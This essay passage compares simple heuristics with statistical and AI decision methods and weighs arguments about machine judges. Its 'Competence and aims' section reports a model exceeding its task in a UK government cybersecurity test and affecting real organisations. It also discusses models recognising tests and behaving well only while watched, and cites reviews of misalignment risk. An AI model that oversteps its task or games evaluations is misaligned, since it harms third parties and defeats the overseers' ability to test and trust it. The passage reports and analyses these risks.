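Regression fit the original data best but predicted new data worst. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

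Take-the-best does well partly because, in many environments, the cues it skips couldn't have changed the answer. Suppose the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, report that Özgür Şimşek looked for this and two related conditions in 51 real data sets and found them very common. In the median data set, a one-reason rule did as well as a linear regression in about 90% of cases.

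The rest of the advantage comes from low variance. Cues usually overlap, and a method that accounts for the overlap has to estimate many more quantities from the same few cases. Take-the-best ranks each cue on its own. When Gigerenzer and Brighton changed the rule to account for the overlap, its accuracy on the city problem fell to about the level of the more complex methods they tested, including programs that learn decision trees.

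Ordinary regression is a fairly weak opponent, however, because statisticians have known for decades how to make it less sensitive to a small sample. *Homo Heuristicus* itself mentions ridge regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero and often predicts better as a result. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a method that pulls the weights towards a heuristic instead. In simplified form, it picks the weights that minimise

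squared prediction errors + θ × (distance between the weights and the heuristic's weights)²

The parameter θ sets how strongly the regression is pulled towards the heuristic's answers. At zero, the method is ordinary regression, and as θ grows, the data matter less until they no longer matter at all. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love examined a similar range of methods, with regression at one end and take-the-best or tallying at the other. Methods in between did better than both extremes in all their simulations. They concluded that ignoring information is never the best policy when computation is not a constraint, and that giving it less weight is better. If they are right, take-the-best wins because chance patterns in a small sample affect it less, and a computer can get the same benefit without ignoring cues.

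### Equal shares against the optimal portfolio

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize in economics for showing how to divide money among investments to get the highest expected return for a given level of risk. To use his method, an investor has to estimate from past prices the average return of each investment, how much that return varies, and how closely the returns move together. A simple alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N investments, which requires no estimates.

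*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising methods with 1/N, the rule of dividing money equally among the available assets, on seven datasets. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on any of the study's measures, which included the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns).

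An example in DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an earlier draft of the article, shows how badly a small error can mislead an optimiser. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, are equally risky, and have a correlation of 0.99. The right answer is to put half the money in each. But suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally risky assets, Markowitz's method sets the shares in proportion to each asset's return minus the correlation times the other's return:

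first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, so the first asset's share is 1.08/0.17, or 635%, and the second's is −535%. An investor with $100 would have to borrow and sell $535 worth of the second asset to buy $635 worth of the first, which is really no better.

Using typical figures for US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split (1/N) among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50 assets. Investors usually use five or ten years. The researchers used 1/N as a benchmark and did not recommend it. They expected optimisation methods to do better when there are few assets, the data cover a long period, and the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal split.

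Gigerenzer often adds that Markowitz divided his own retirement savings equally. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, a blog post on the dispute, quotes Markowitz as saying he did this to avoid regret, a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Collins also describes an objection by Mark Kritzman and two co-authors, who blamed the result on using only the last few years' returns as the forecast. In February 2009, an investor who relied on the previous five years would have expected shares to lose more than 5% a year and bonds to gain about 3%, and nobody who expected that would hold shares. Kritzman and his co-authors found that optimised portfolios did better than equally divided ones when the forecasts came from longer histories, or even when they were invented but plausible.

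Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six data sets that ran to 2023. Again no method beat equal shares on every data set and every measure, although more methods did so in at least one case than in the original study. The results depended heavily on the data set. On a set of industry portfolios, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, against 0.22 for equal shares. On a set that grouped companies by size and value, its ratio was 0.42, against 0.19. But on that same set it did worse than equal shares on another measure, the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one.

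Collins notes that someone also has to decide what to divide the money equally among. Three share funds and two bond funds could count as five investments or as two, and the heuristic doesn't specify which.

### Last week's figure against Google

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a program that used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu. Engineers chose 45 search terms from some 50 million candidates. In 2009 the program missed the swine flu outbreak, which spread in spring and summer, because it was based on years when flu came in winter. Google then expanded the list to about 160 terms. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google closed the service in 2015.

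Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested Google's program against what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu this week will equal last week's official figure. Over more than eight years of weekly data, the heuristic's average error was 0.20 percentage points and the program's was 0.38. Always predicting no flu would have given an average error of about 1.8 points. Because the official figures are later revised, the researchers repeated the test with the numbers first published each week. The heuristic's error was then 0.27 and the program's 0.42, but a simple regression on last week's figure did slightly better than either, at 0.24.

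Suppose sales at the baker's second shop stay steady at an average of 52, with a day-to-day variance of 36. Always predicting 52 then gives a mean squared error of 36. The heuristic of predicting yesterday's sales gives 72, because yesterday's chance variation adds to today's. But if a school opens nearby and average sales jump to 70, predicting 52 gives an error of 18² + 36 = 360, while the heuristic's error is back to 72 by the second day. The heuristic becomes more accurate than predicting the old average once the average has shifted by more than the standard deviation, which is 6 here.

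The Oxford economist Jennifer Castle accepts that the heuristic beat Google but disputes the reason. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that it won because it adapts quickly, and that a complex model can adapt quickly too. A model that always predicts the long-run average is one of the simplest possible, yet it would do very badly after a shift. She also points out that last week's figure is a poor guide when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the heuristic always predicts half the true number. Castle also thinks forecasters can control overfitting. With 10,000 possible predictors and a strict enough statistical test, only about one irrelevant predictor should get through by chance.

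In a reply to their commentators, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) offer another heuristic, which takes the latest trend into account. This addresses part of Castle's objection, but it also means that someone must judge which of the two heuristics suits the current stage of an epidemic.

The flu test, the comparison of regression with take-the-best, and the comparison of optimisers with equal shares all tested formulas against other formulas, without human forecasters. A clerk or a computer could apply any of these heuristics, so they all count as mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense. The results show that ignoring information can be wise, but a person may ignore the wrong information, or different information on different days.

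A heuristic that managers actually used provides more direct evidence. Managers at an airline and a clothing company treated customers who had bought nothing for nine months as lost. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model built for the purpose. The rule and the model did equally well at an online music shop. But researchers tested the rule rather than the managers, who may not have applied it every time.

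### Stable and unstable worlds

Gigerenzer concludes from these cases that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He calls this the stable-world principle in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. He applies it to every algorithm, however large, that uses the past to predict an uncertain future. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) gives chess and Go as examples of well-defined, stable problems.

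The principle rests on a distinction he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as roulette, people can list everything that might happen and what would follow from it. Most important decisions belong to large worlds, where nobody can complete the list. A company launching a new product can't assign sensible probabilities to events it hasn't thought of.

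Older forecasts provide some evidence for the principle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 1998 book by William Sherden, who found that economists predicted steady quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, but did worse on volatile ones such as interest rates. But Castle notes that a highly complex program won the M4 competition, a large contest in which forecasters predicted thousands of business and economic series.

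Language models are a harder test of the stable-world principle. Their success in mathematics fits the principle, because a proof is either valid or not and the rules don't change. But they also hold conversations on almost any subject and write programs from vague instructions, and nobody could list in advance all the requests they will receive. So if the principle is a claim about which tasks complex algorithms can do well, it is wrong, or at least much too narrow. A defender could answer that language and programming are stable because they change slowly and provide enormous amounts of data. But then we could predict little from the principle, since we would learn which worlds are stable by seeing where the algorithms succeed.

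The statistical argument also needs updating, because predictions do not always keep getting worse as a model gains more adjustable settings than its data can support. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error on new cases often rises as expected, then falls again when a model becomes very large. A big neural network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. The trade-off between bias and variance still holds, but counting a model's settings is a poor way to judge its variance.

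The principle is more convincing as a claim about predicting the future. A model that learned from text written before a new virus appeared can't have learned how that virus spreads. But many language models can now search the web, so one could look up last week's figure and apply the recency heuristic itself. Google Flu Trends couldn't do this, so its failure is weak evidence about language models that can search.

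### When it pays to stop thinking

A more modest defence of human judgment is that shortcuts lose accuracy, but this loss should be weighed against the effort needed to avoid it. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation, taking into account how much of each a decision uses. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos explain this with a frontier, the set of options where a person can't gain accuracy without more effort. Someone on the frontier will still make errors, but these are not signs of irrationality.

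The psychologists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues applied this idea to anchoring in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018). In their model, a person starts at the anchor and makes a series of small adjustments, which tend to move the estimate towards values that fit what the person knows. Each adjustment takes about the same time, but early ones help a lot and later ones less and less. A sensible person stops when the likely improvement from another adjustment no longer justifies the time, which leaves the estimate too close to the anchor.

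A simplified example with an invented figure for mental effort shows how this works in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. Suppose that someone with unlimited thought would estimate 35% from what they know about the United Nations. The wheel stops at 65, so the gap is 30 points. Each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap and takes effort that counts as much as two points of error.

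| Adjustments made | Estimate | Remaining gap | Gain from one more adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 59.0 | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 9.8 | 1.97 |

A sixth adjustment would gain slightly less than the two-point penalty for making it, so the person stops at about 45. Someone whose wheel stopped at 10 would also make five adjustments and end at about 27. In the real experiment, the medians were 45 and 25. The match isn't evidence for the model, because other invented penalties would give other answers, but it shows that a large anchoring effect doesn't require a large mistake about when to stop.

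The model predicts that people will adjust more when the penalty for errors is higher and less when the penalty for taking time is higher. In another 2018 article, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues reported two experiments that varied these penalties separately. Participants behaved as predicted, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or got it from the experimenters.

Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment for accuracy did not reduce anchoring is awkward for this account. Lieder and colleagues argue that their model can explain why rewards have often mattered less when an experimenter supplies the anchor. The model accounts less well for the choice of starting point. It can show that stopping at 45 is reasonable for someone who started at 65, but this doesn't justify starting at 65, since a person who has any idea how many African countries there are could start from that idea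 and ignore the wheel.

### Do these defences excuse too much?

An ingenious defender could make almost any mistake look sensible by finding an environment that suits it or by pointing to the effort that thinking takes. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", meaning an unwillingness to say that any answer is wrong. Gigerenzer had argued that some famous errors largely disappear when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit a description, instead of the probability that one person does. Kahneman and Tversky answered that judgments of frequency can be badly biased too.

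In 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' answers to many of the classic problems with their scores on tests of cognitive ability. On several problems, students with higher scores were more likely to give the textbook answer. That would be odd if the textbook answer reflected only a narrow standard that researchers had imposed. Stanovich and West called the view that people's reasoning is already as it should be Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

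Their evidence is a problem for anyone who thinks the textbook answers are wrong, but it is what we would expect under resource rationality, because people with more mental capacity can think further before they stop. Stanovich and West concluded that limited capacity explains part of the gap on several tasks. On some other problems, the abler students were no more likely to give the textbook answer, and Stanovich and West accepted that the standard might be wrong there.

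Stanovich has also stressed that environments can be hostile to shortcuts. A shopper who prefers familiar brands may choose well when good products become famous, but badly when a company has just bought a lot of advertising. Gigerenzer could agree, since he holds that a heuristic fails in the wrong environment. But the example weakens the general claim that shortcuts suit the world, because other people have an interest in changing the world to exploit those shortcuts.

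In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accepts that everyone makes errors. He says the dispute is about whether a given rule of logic or statistics is a sensible standard for the task at hand. He accuses his opponents of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error or none at all. He also objects to the idea that biases are as hard to remove as visual illusions.

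His best evidence on that point concerns medical tests. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Most people can't work out how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. The problem is much easier in whole numbers. Of 100 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. Nine of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of those with a positive result are ill. In one study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% could correctly interpret a positive breast-cancer screening test when they received the information as probabilities. After they learned to translate it into whole numbers, 87% could. College students who took a two-hour course went from 10% correct answers to 90%, and still scored 90% three months later.

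These figures support training people as an alternative to replacing them. But before the training, about four in five of these specialists got an important question wrong, and such errors can harm patients even if human shortcuts generally work well.

The objection that this defense excuses too much is weakest against the heuristics that Gigerenzer has written down step by step, because tests can show that another method does better. In one of the artificial environments in *Homo Heuristicus*, take-the-best did worse than its more elaborate variant. The objection is stronger when a defender sees an odd answer first and then thinks of an environment or cost that would justify it. Lieder and Griffiths's experiments avoided this by fixing the costs in advance.

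### What each defence means for machines

If people anchor because further thought takes too much effort, a machine that can think further with less effort should anchor less. In the wheel example, if the effort of each adjustment counted for 0.5 points instead of 2, it would be worth taking 12 steps instead of five, and the final estimate would be 37 instead of 45. Resource rationality can therefore justify a person's anchoring and still be a reason to prefer the machine. This holds only if the machine uses its extra computation on that problem. A language model that has picked up anchored answers from human writing might repeat them even when further thought would take little effort.

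A faster computer does not solve the problem of scarce data. Given the same mistaken estimate of 9%, it would still recommend putting 635% of the money into one asset. A machine with only 120 months of prices from a changing market needs some bias as much as an investor with the same prices does. It could get that bias from a heuristic, a penalty like θ, or what it learned earlier on related problems.

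A machine may also have more data than any person. A doctor who has seen 20 cases of a rare disease may be wise to rely on one good sign, while a program with the records of 20,000 similar patients could reliably estimate how much weight to give each of many signs. This advantage disappears if the disease or its treatment has changed since most of those records were made. For some questions, there are no more data to collect. The United States, for example, has held only about 60 presidential elections, under very different conditions.

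Some problems are hard even with complete information. Gigerenzer's example is finding the shortest route through a number of towns. With 61 towns, there are already more possible routes than atoms in the universe, so checking every route is impossible, but programs using clever methods have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. People have to settle for a reasonable route, and machines often do too, though on fewer and larger problems.

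So a defense of human shortcuts is not necessarily an argument against AI. Gigerenzer himself promotes "psychological AI," his term for building algorithms from the heuristics people use. One of his examples is the recency heuristic for flu. A computer that runs a good heuristic is also free of noise, as Goldberg's equations were.

Someone still has to judge which heuristic fits the case, such as whether an epidemic has entered a phase where last week's figure will be misleading. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, people make that choice mostly unconsciously, and researchers are far from fully understanding how. Their comparisons are between formulas, so they can't show whether people or machines would be better at choosing a heuristic.

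## The case that fewer errors would not be enough

Meehl and Gigerenzer disagree about how well people judge, but both rate a method by how often it gets the right answer. Other writers think even a more accurate machine should not make certain decisions. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, called judging "an inherently human business" in June 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He accepts that AI can help a judge work through the documents in a complex fraud case, but he thinks a judge also needs empathy, and that moral and emotional responses are part of the work.

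In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to programs that learn from data to predict a person's future and so help decide what happens to that person, such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They studied eight such systems and concluded that the same seven objections apply to all of them. Some of the objections are about whether the systems are as accurate as their developers advertise, and a better model could overcome those. The 2023 draft called such systems presumptively illegitimate, but the abstract of the 2024 version said instead that they fail on their own terms, which is a weaker argument against a system that succeeds.

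### Deciding what counts as an error

Someone who knows a defendant's exact risk still has to decide how much risk is too much. Let p be the probability that the defendant will commit a crime if released, C the harm of that crime, and J the harm of jailing someone who would have committed none. Leaving other costs aside, jail does less expected harm than release when

p × C > (1 − p) × J, or equivalently p > J / (C + J)

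If a crime by a released defendant is four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, the threshold for jailing is a 20% risk of crime. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A defendant with a 30% risk would be jailed under the first view but released under the second, although both use the same perfect prediction. Error rates alone therefore can't show which decisions are better, because someone must first decide how heavily to count each kind of error.

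Sunstein agrees that this choice comes first. In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he asks whether it is worse to refuse benefits to people who deserve them or to pay people who don't. He might accept a program that paid a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, but not one that paid ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. A legislature could decide how much weight to give each kind of error and leave an algorithm to apply that decision. Human judges have thresholds too, but they rarely state them, and one judge's may differ from another's. Wang and colleagues themselves list as a weakness of human judgment that nobody has to state its goals, even vaguely.

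Publishing a threshold helps less when the data leave out what people care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but their records show arrests. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous than they are, and a program can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime. Better records might narrow that gap, but they would not help if a police force wanted more speeding tickets and the public wanted safer roads, another of Wang and colleagues' examples.

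Recht similarly argues that doctors and judges often use their discretion to consider benefits that a score leaves out. In Stevenson and Doleac's sentencing study, the judges who departed from risk scores to be lenient with young defendants may have misjudged the risk, or they may have thought that young people deserve a second chance even at some risk. Counting reoffences can't show whether the judges made a mistake or had a different view of what punishment is for.

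Accurate predictions can also lead to poor decisions because they don't show what would help. Wang and colleagues describe a student who is likely to leave school because of a planned move to another city. Extra support would do more for a student who is failing, even if both have the same predicted risk. Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the bail study, and his colleagues have argued that some policy decisions need only a prediction, as when someone checks for rain before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, whereas setting a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, therefore favours designing and evaluating these systems as interventions. Comparing what happens to people with and without the system would address this part of the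 objection.

### When fair treatment has two meanings

Treating groups equally involves another choice of values. Suppose a program flags defendants as high-risk in two groups of 100 people, and people in group A reoffend more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% |
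| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

The same percentage of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the program flags the same percentage of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The program could flag fewer people in group A, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect method can make all three percentages the same in both groups.

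Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness is a political question that no choice of statistic can answer. But the arithmetic applies equally to human judges, so it is not a reason to prefer them. A perfect predictor would avoid the problem because it would flag nobody wrongly, but Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict crime that accurately, partly because some crimes are unplanned.

### Reasons, appeals and someone to answer for the decision

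Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Officials expect 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but they don't know what to dispute, because the program used a wide range of facts about their lives, including their behaviour at school. Someone with a false entry in a school record would have no way to find it. A more accurate system would put fewer people in this position, but it wouldn't help those who were still in it. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million cases. Proper appeals would help, but Wang and colleagues argue that running them would use up some of the savings that made the system attractive.

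Recht adds that people care more about how a decision affects them than about its average effect. He quotes a 1942 argument by the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport argued that the individual either will or won't reoffend, for reasons of his own. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered such arguments by saying that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their earlier patients either. Hill's answer is a good defence of using statistics as evidence, but a defendant can accept the statistics and still want a chance to explain why they don't fit their case.

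Defenders of machines reply that human courts often fall short of this ideal. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is a debate speech that the lawyer Zoe McCallum presents as Claude's, with a warning that it may not express either author's views. According to the speech, judges mostly construct their reasons after deciding, and those reasons don't always match their thinking. Research on how models produce answers internally might eventually make a model's reasons easier to check than a judge's, though the speech describes this research as contested.

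A judge's written reasons are useful even when they don't describe how the judge really decided, because they commit the court to a ground that a higher court can reject. A language model can write such reasons too, so the complaint about West Dakota's unexplained score applies less to language models. Simple formulas also avoid much of the problem. An official could explain in one sentence a formula that uses two facts about a defendant, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which such a formula predicted nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 facts.

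But reasons alone don't make anyone answerable. If a court keeps making the same mistake, people can blame its judges or the ministry that runs it. They can't usefully blame a model, so even if models improved, legislators would have to decide whether the developer or the public body that bought the model must put things right.

Human decision-making is not always accountable either. Sunstein compares asylum decisions to a lottery when the result depends on which judge hears the case. Recht writes that Burgess hoped his count of favourable factors would make parole fairer, less political and more generous. According to the speech on Inforrm, England's Crown Court has a backlog of 80,000 cases, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial. Waits that long make a right to a human hearing less valuable.

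The speech's claim that a machine at least has a published error rate is less convincing. Wang and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how well most of these systems predict, because the companies disclose so little. A public body that wanted the error rate published would have to require it as a condition of buying the system.

Sumption also predicts that people will accept an unwelcome decision less readily from a machine. Sunstein thinks approval would rise if people saw evidence that algorithms make fewer mistakes than judges. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a commentary on the speech, Downes (2026) accepts that humans are far more biased than AI but says that being judged by a machine still doesn't feel right. He wonders if this feeling is itself a bias, and concludes that people sense differences between cases that they can't put into words. If he is right, sensing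 those differences should make human decisions more accurate, which researchers can test. But even if machines proved more accurate in every such test, people might still be less willing to accept unwelcome decisions from them, as Sumption predicts.

### Competence and aims

A bias test measures whether a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but it reveals little about what the model would try to achieve if its decisions had real effects. A loan officer can be excellent at estimating which borrowers will repay and still take bribes. Researchers call the corresponding problem in AI "misalignment", where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

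Skilled models sometimes behave in ways nobody wanted. In nine of 43 runs of a UK government cybersecurity test, a capable model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some related incidents partly to weak security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a familiar human bias, but a willingness to do harm is not a mistake of judgment, and a test for anchoring would not detect it.

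Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

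This is a problem for the argument from human bias, in which the growing capability of models is a reason to hand them decisions. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much, that reassurance weakens as the case for using them gets stronger. It may already be weakening. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low in February 2026 to low in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

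These reviews are about catastrophes, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would treat a benefits claim honestly. The objection doesn't apply to Burgess's count or Goldberg's equations, because those are sums and have no aims. Human officials can have bad aims too, and a model is much easier to examine. An auditor can give it thousands of cases, then change one detail, such as the applicant's name, and run them all again, which nobody could do with a judge. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without one serious failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

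That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model could then behave well only while it is being tested, as an applicant for a judgeship can behave well until the appointment. The auditor's large sample does not protect against this, since all 3,000 cases could mislead in the same way. Outside auditors also depend on what a developer lets them see or publish. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying that the details could help other AI developers.

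### Taking a decision back

A hospital that regrets adopting a diagnostic program can switch it off, provided that its doctors can still make the diagnosis. Recht warns that professionals who defer to software for too long lose their expertise, and that following mechanical rules makes them complacent. The loss would be more serious if every hospital used the same program, because no hospital would have doctors who had kept their skills, and the same error could occur everywhere at once.

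Past failures suggest that institutions can reverse course, but doing so can take years and may depend on people who can still do the work themselves. The American company Epic released a program in 2017 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the study and the news reports that followed. Outside researchers took four years to reveal the problem, and hospitals still had doctors who could recognise sepsis without the program.

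Handing a decision to an algorithm can also remove the evidence that would reveal a mistake. The bail study depended on differences between lenient and strict judges, which would disappear if one algorithm decided every case with the same threshold. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital program that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. These patients did better because doctors had sent them to intensive care, so a hospital that trusted the program might have withdrawn the care that made them appear low-risk.

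A government could guard against this by continuing to send a random sample of cases to people. Suppose that a machine makes mistakes in 10% of cases and people in 15%. If people decide one case in 20, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.25%, while some officials stay in practice and researchers can keep comparing them with the machine. However, those whose cases are in the sample face the higher error rate, and they might reasonably object.

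Human institutions can be hard to change too. According to the speech on Inforrm, the share of judges who are Black rose only from 1.4% to 1.6% in ten years. A developer could retrain a model far faster if the people relying on it could tell something was wrong.

### Who has to prove the case

Wang and colleagues want developers to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They say that campaigners currently have to prove the harm afterwards. Sunstein would compare the harm from errors and the resources spent on making decisions under each method, and consider the algorithm wherever it does better. The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues' rule would then leave the decision with a human.

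Keeping human deciders also harms people. If officials who decide 100,000 claims a year are wrong in 15% of them and a machine would be wrong in 10%, each year of delay means 5,000 more wrong decisions. The people harmed are harder to notice than the victims of a faulty program, because nobody knows which of them the machine would have treated correctly. Sunstein also distinguishes between algorithms that advise and algorithms that decide, and considers the second more controversial. Using a machine as an adviser could prevent some of the errors and leave a person answerable, but only if that person can tell when the advice is wrong.

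Better models would weaken some of these objections much more than others. Suppose a bail program accurately estimated every defendant's risk in every district and never treated an arrest as proof of a crime. Most of Wang and colleagues' complaints about accuracy would disappear. Someone would still have to choose between a risk threshold of 20% and one of 50%, and answer to the person in jail for that choice. Concern about the program's aims might even grow as it became more capable, unless researchers also found better ways to check what a model is trying to do. Courts would also find the program harder to give up, because after years of relying on its near-perfect predictions, few judges would have practice making their own.

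## Which classic biases are costly errors outside the laboratory

The argument from human bias assumes that when people depart from a standard, they are making errors that harm their real decisions. Support for this varies widely among the best-known findings. Some describe errors that probably harm people, others describe errors that nobody has shown to matter outside the laboratory, and one famous finding resulted from a mistake by the researchers.

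### Base rates and the mammogram problem

The base rate of a disease is the share of people who have it, and base-rate neglect is the tendency to give that share too little weight. In the usual example, set out in *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. To find how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, divide the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

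(80% × 1%) / (80% × 1% + 9.6% × 99%) = 0.8% / 10.3% = 7.8%

The same calculation can be done in counts, starting with 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and eight of them, or 7.8%, have cancer.

Counts clearly help people solve such problems, but most people still fail. Stefan Krauss and his co-authors cite a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of participants solved the problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 24% when they were given as counts. Some experiments have shown larger gains, although Pighin (2016) argues that one reported benefit came from lenient marking, which accepted answers that people had reached by a common mistake.

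Doctors make the same kind of error about their own patients. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. According to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, the typical estimate of the chance of cancer in a healthy 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence indicates it is below 10%. For a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, the practitioners estimated a 95% chance of pneumonia, when it is at most 65%.

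In every scenario, the practitioners' estimates were also too high before any test. So part of their mistake was starting from a wrong base rate rather than neglecting one they knew. Morgan and colleagues think these overestimates probably contribute to overdiagnosis and unnecessary care, but they surveyed opinions and did not follow patients. Base-rate neglect is still an error, and probably a costly one in medicine.

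### Linda and the 1996 exchange

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. When people saw just those two options, 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

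According to Gigerenzer, the conjunction fallacy is one of the errors that largely disappear when researchers ask for a count out of 100 people. He also denied that a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller, has a probability at all. If he is right, people break no rule of probability when they call Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Other critics think that participants don't read "probable" and "and" as a mathematician would.

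In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had themselves discovered that people make the conjunction error less often with counts than with percentages (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). When they asked about men in a health survey, 65% of participants made the error with percentages and 25% with counts.

They also showed that asking for counts doesn't always help. They told Stanford students that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description. Of the students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups each estimated one number, the group asked about feminist bank tellers gave higher estimates.

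Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky thought this as unreasonable as dismissing a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs. Collins sides with Kahneman and Tversky on this point. The two groups' estimates can't both have been accurate, even though each student was coherent.

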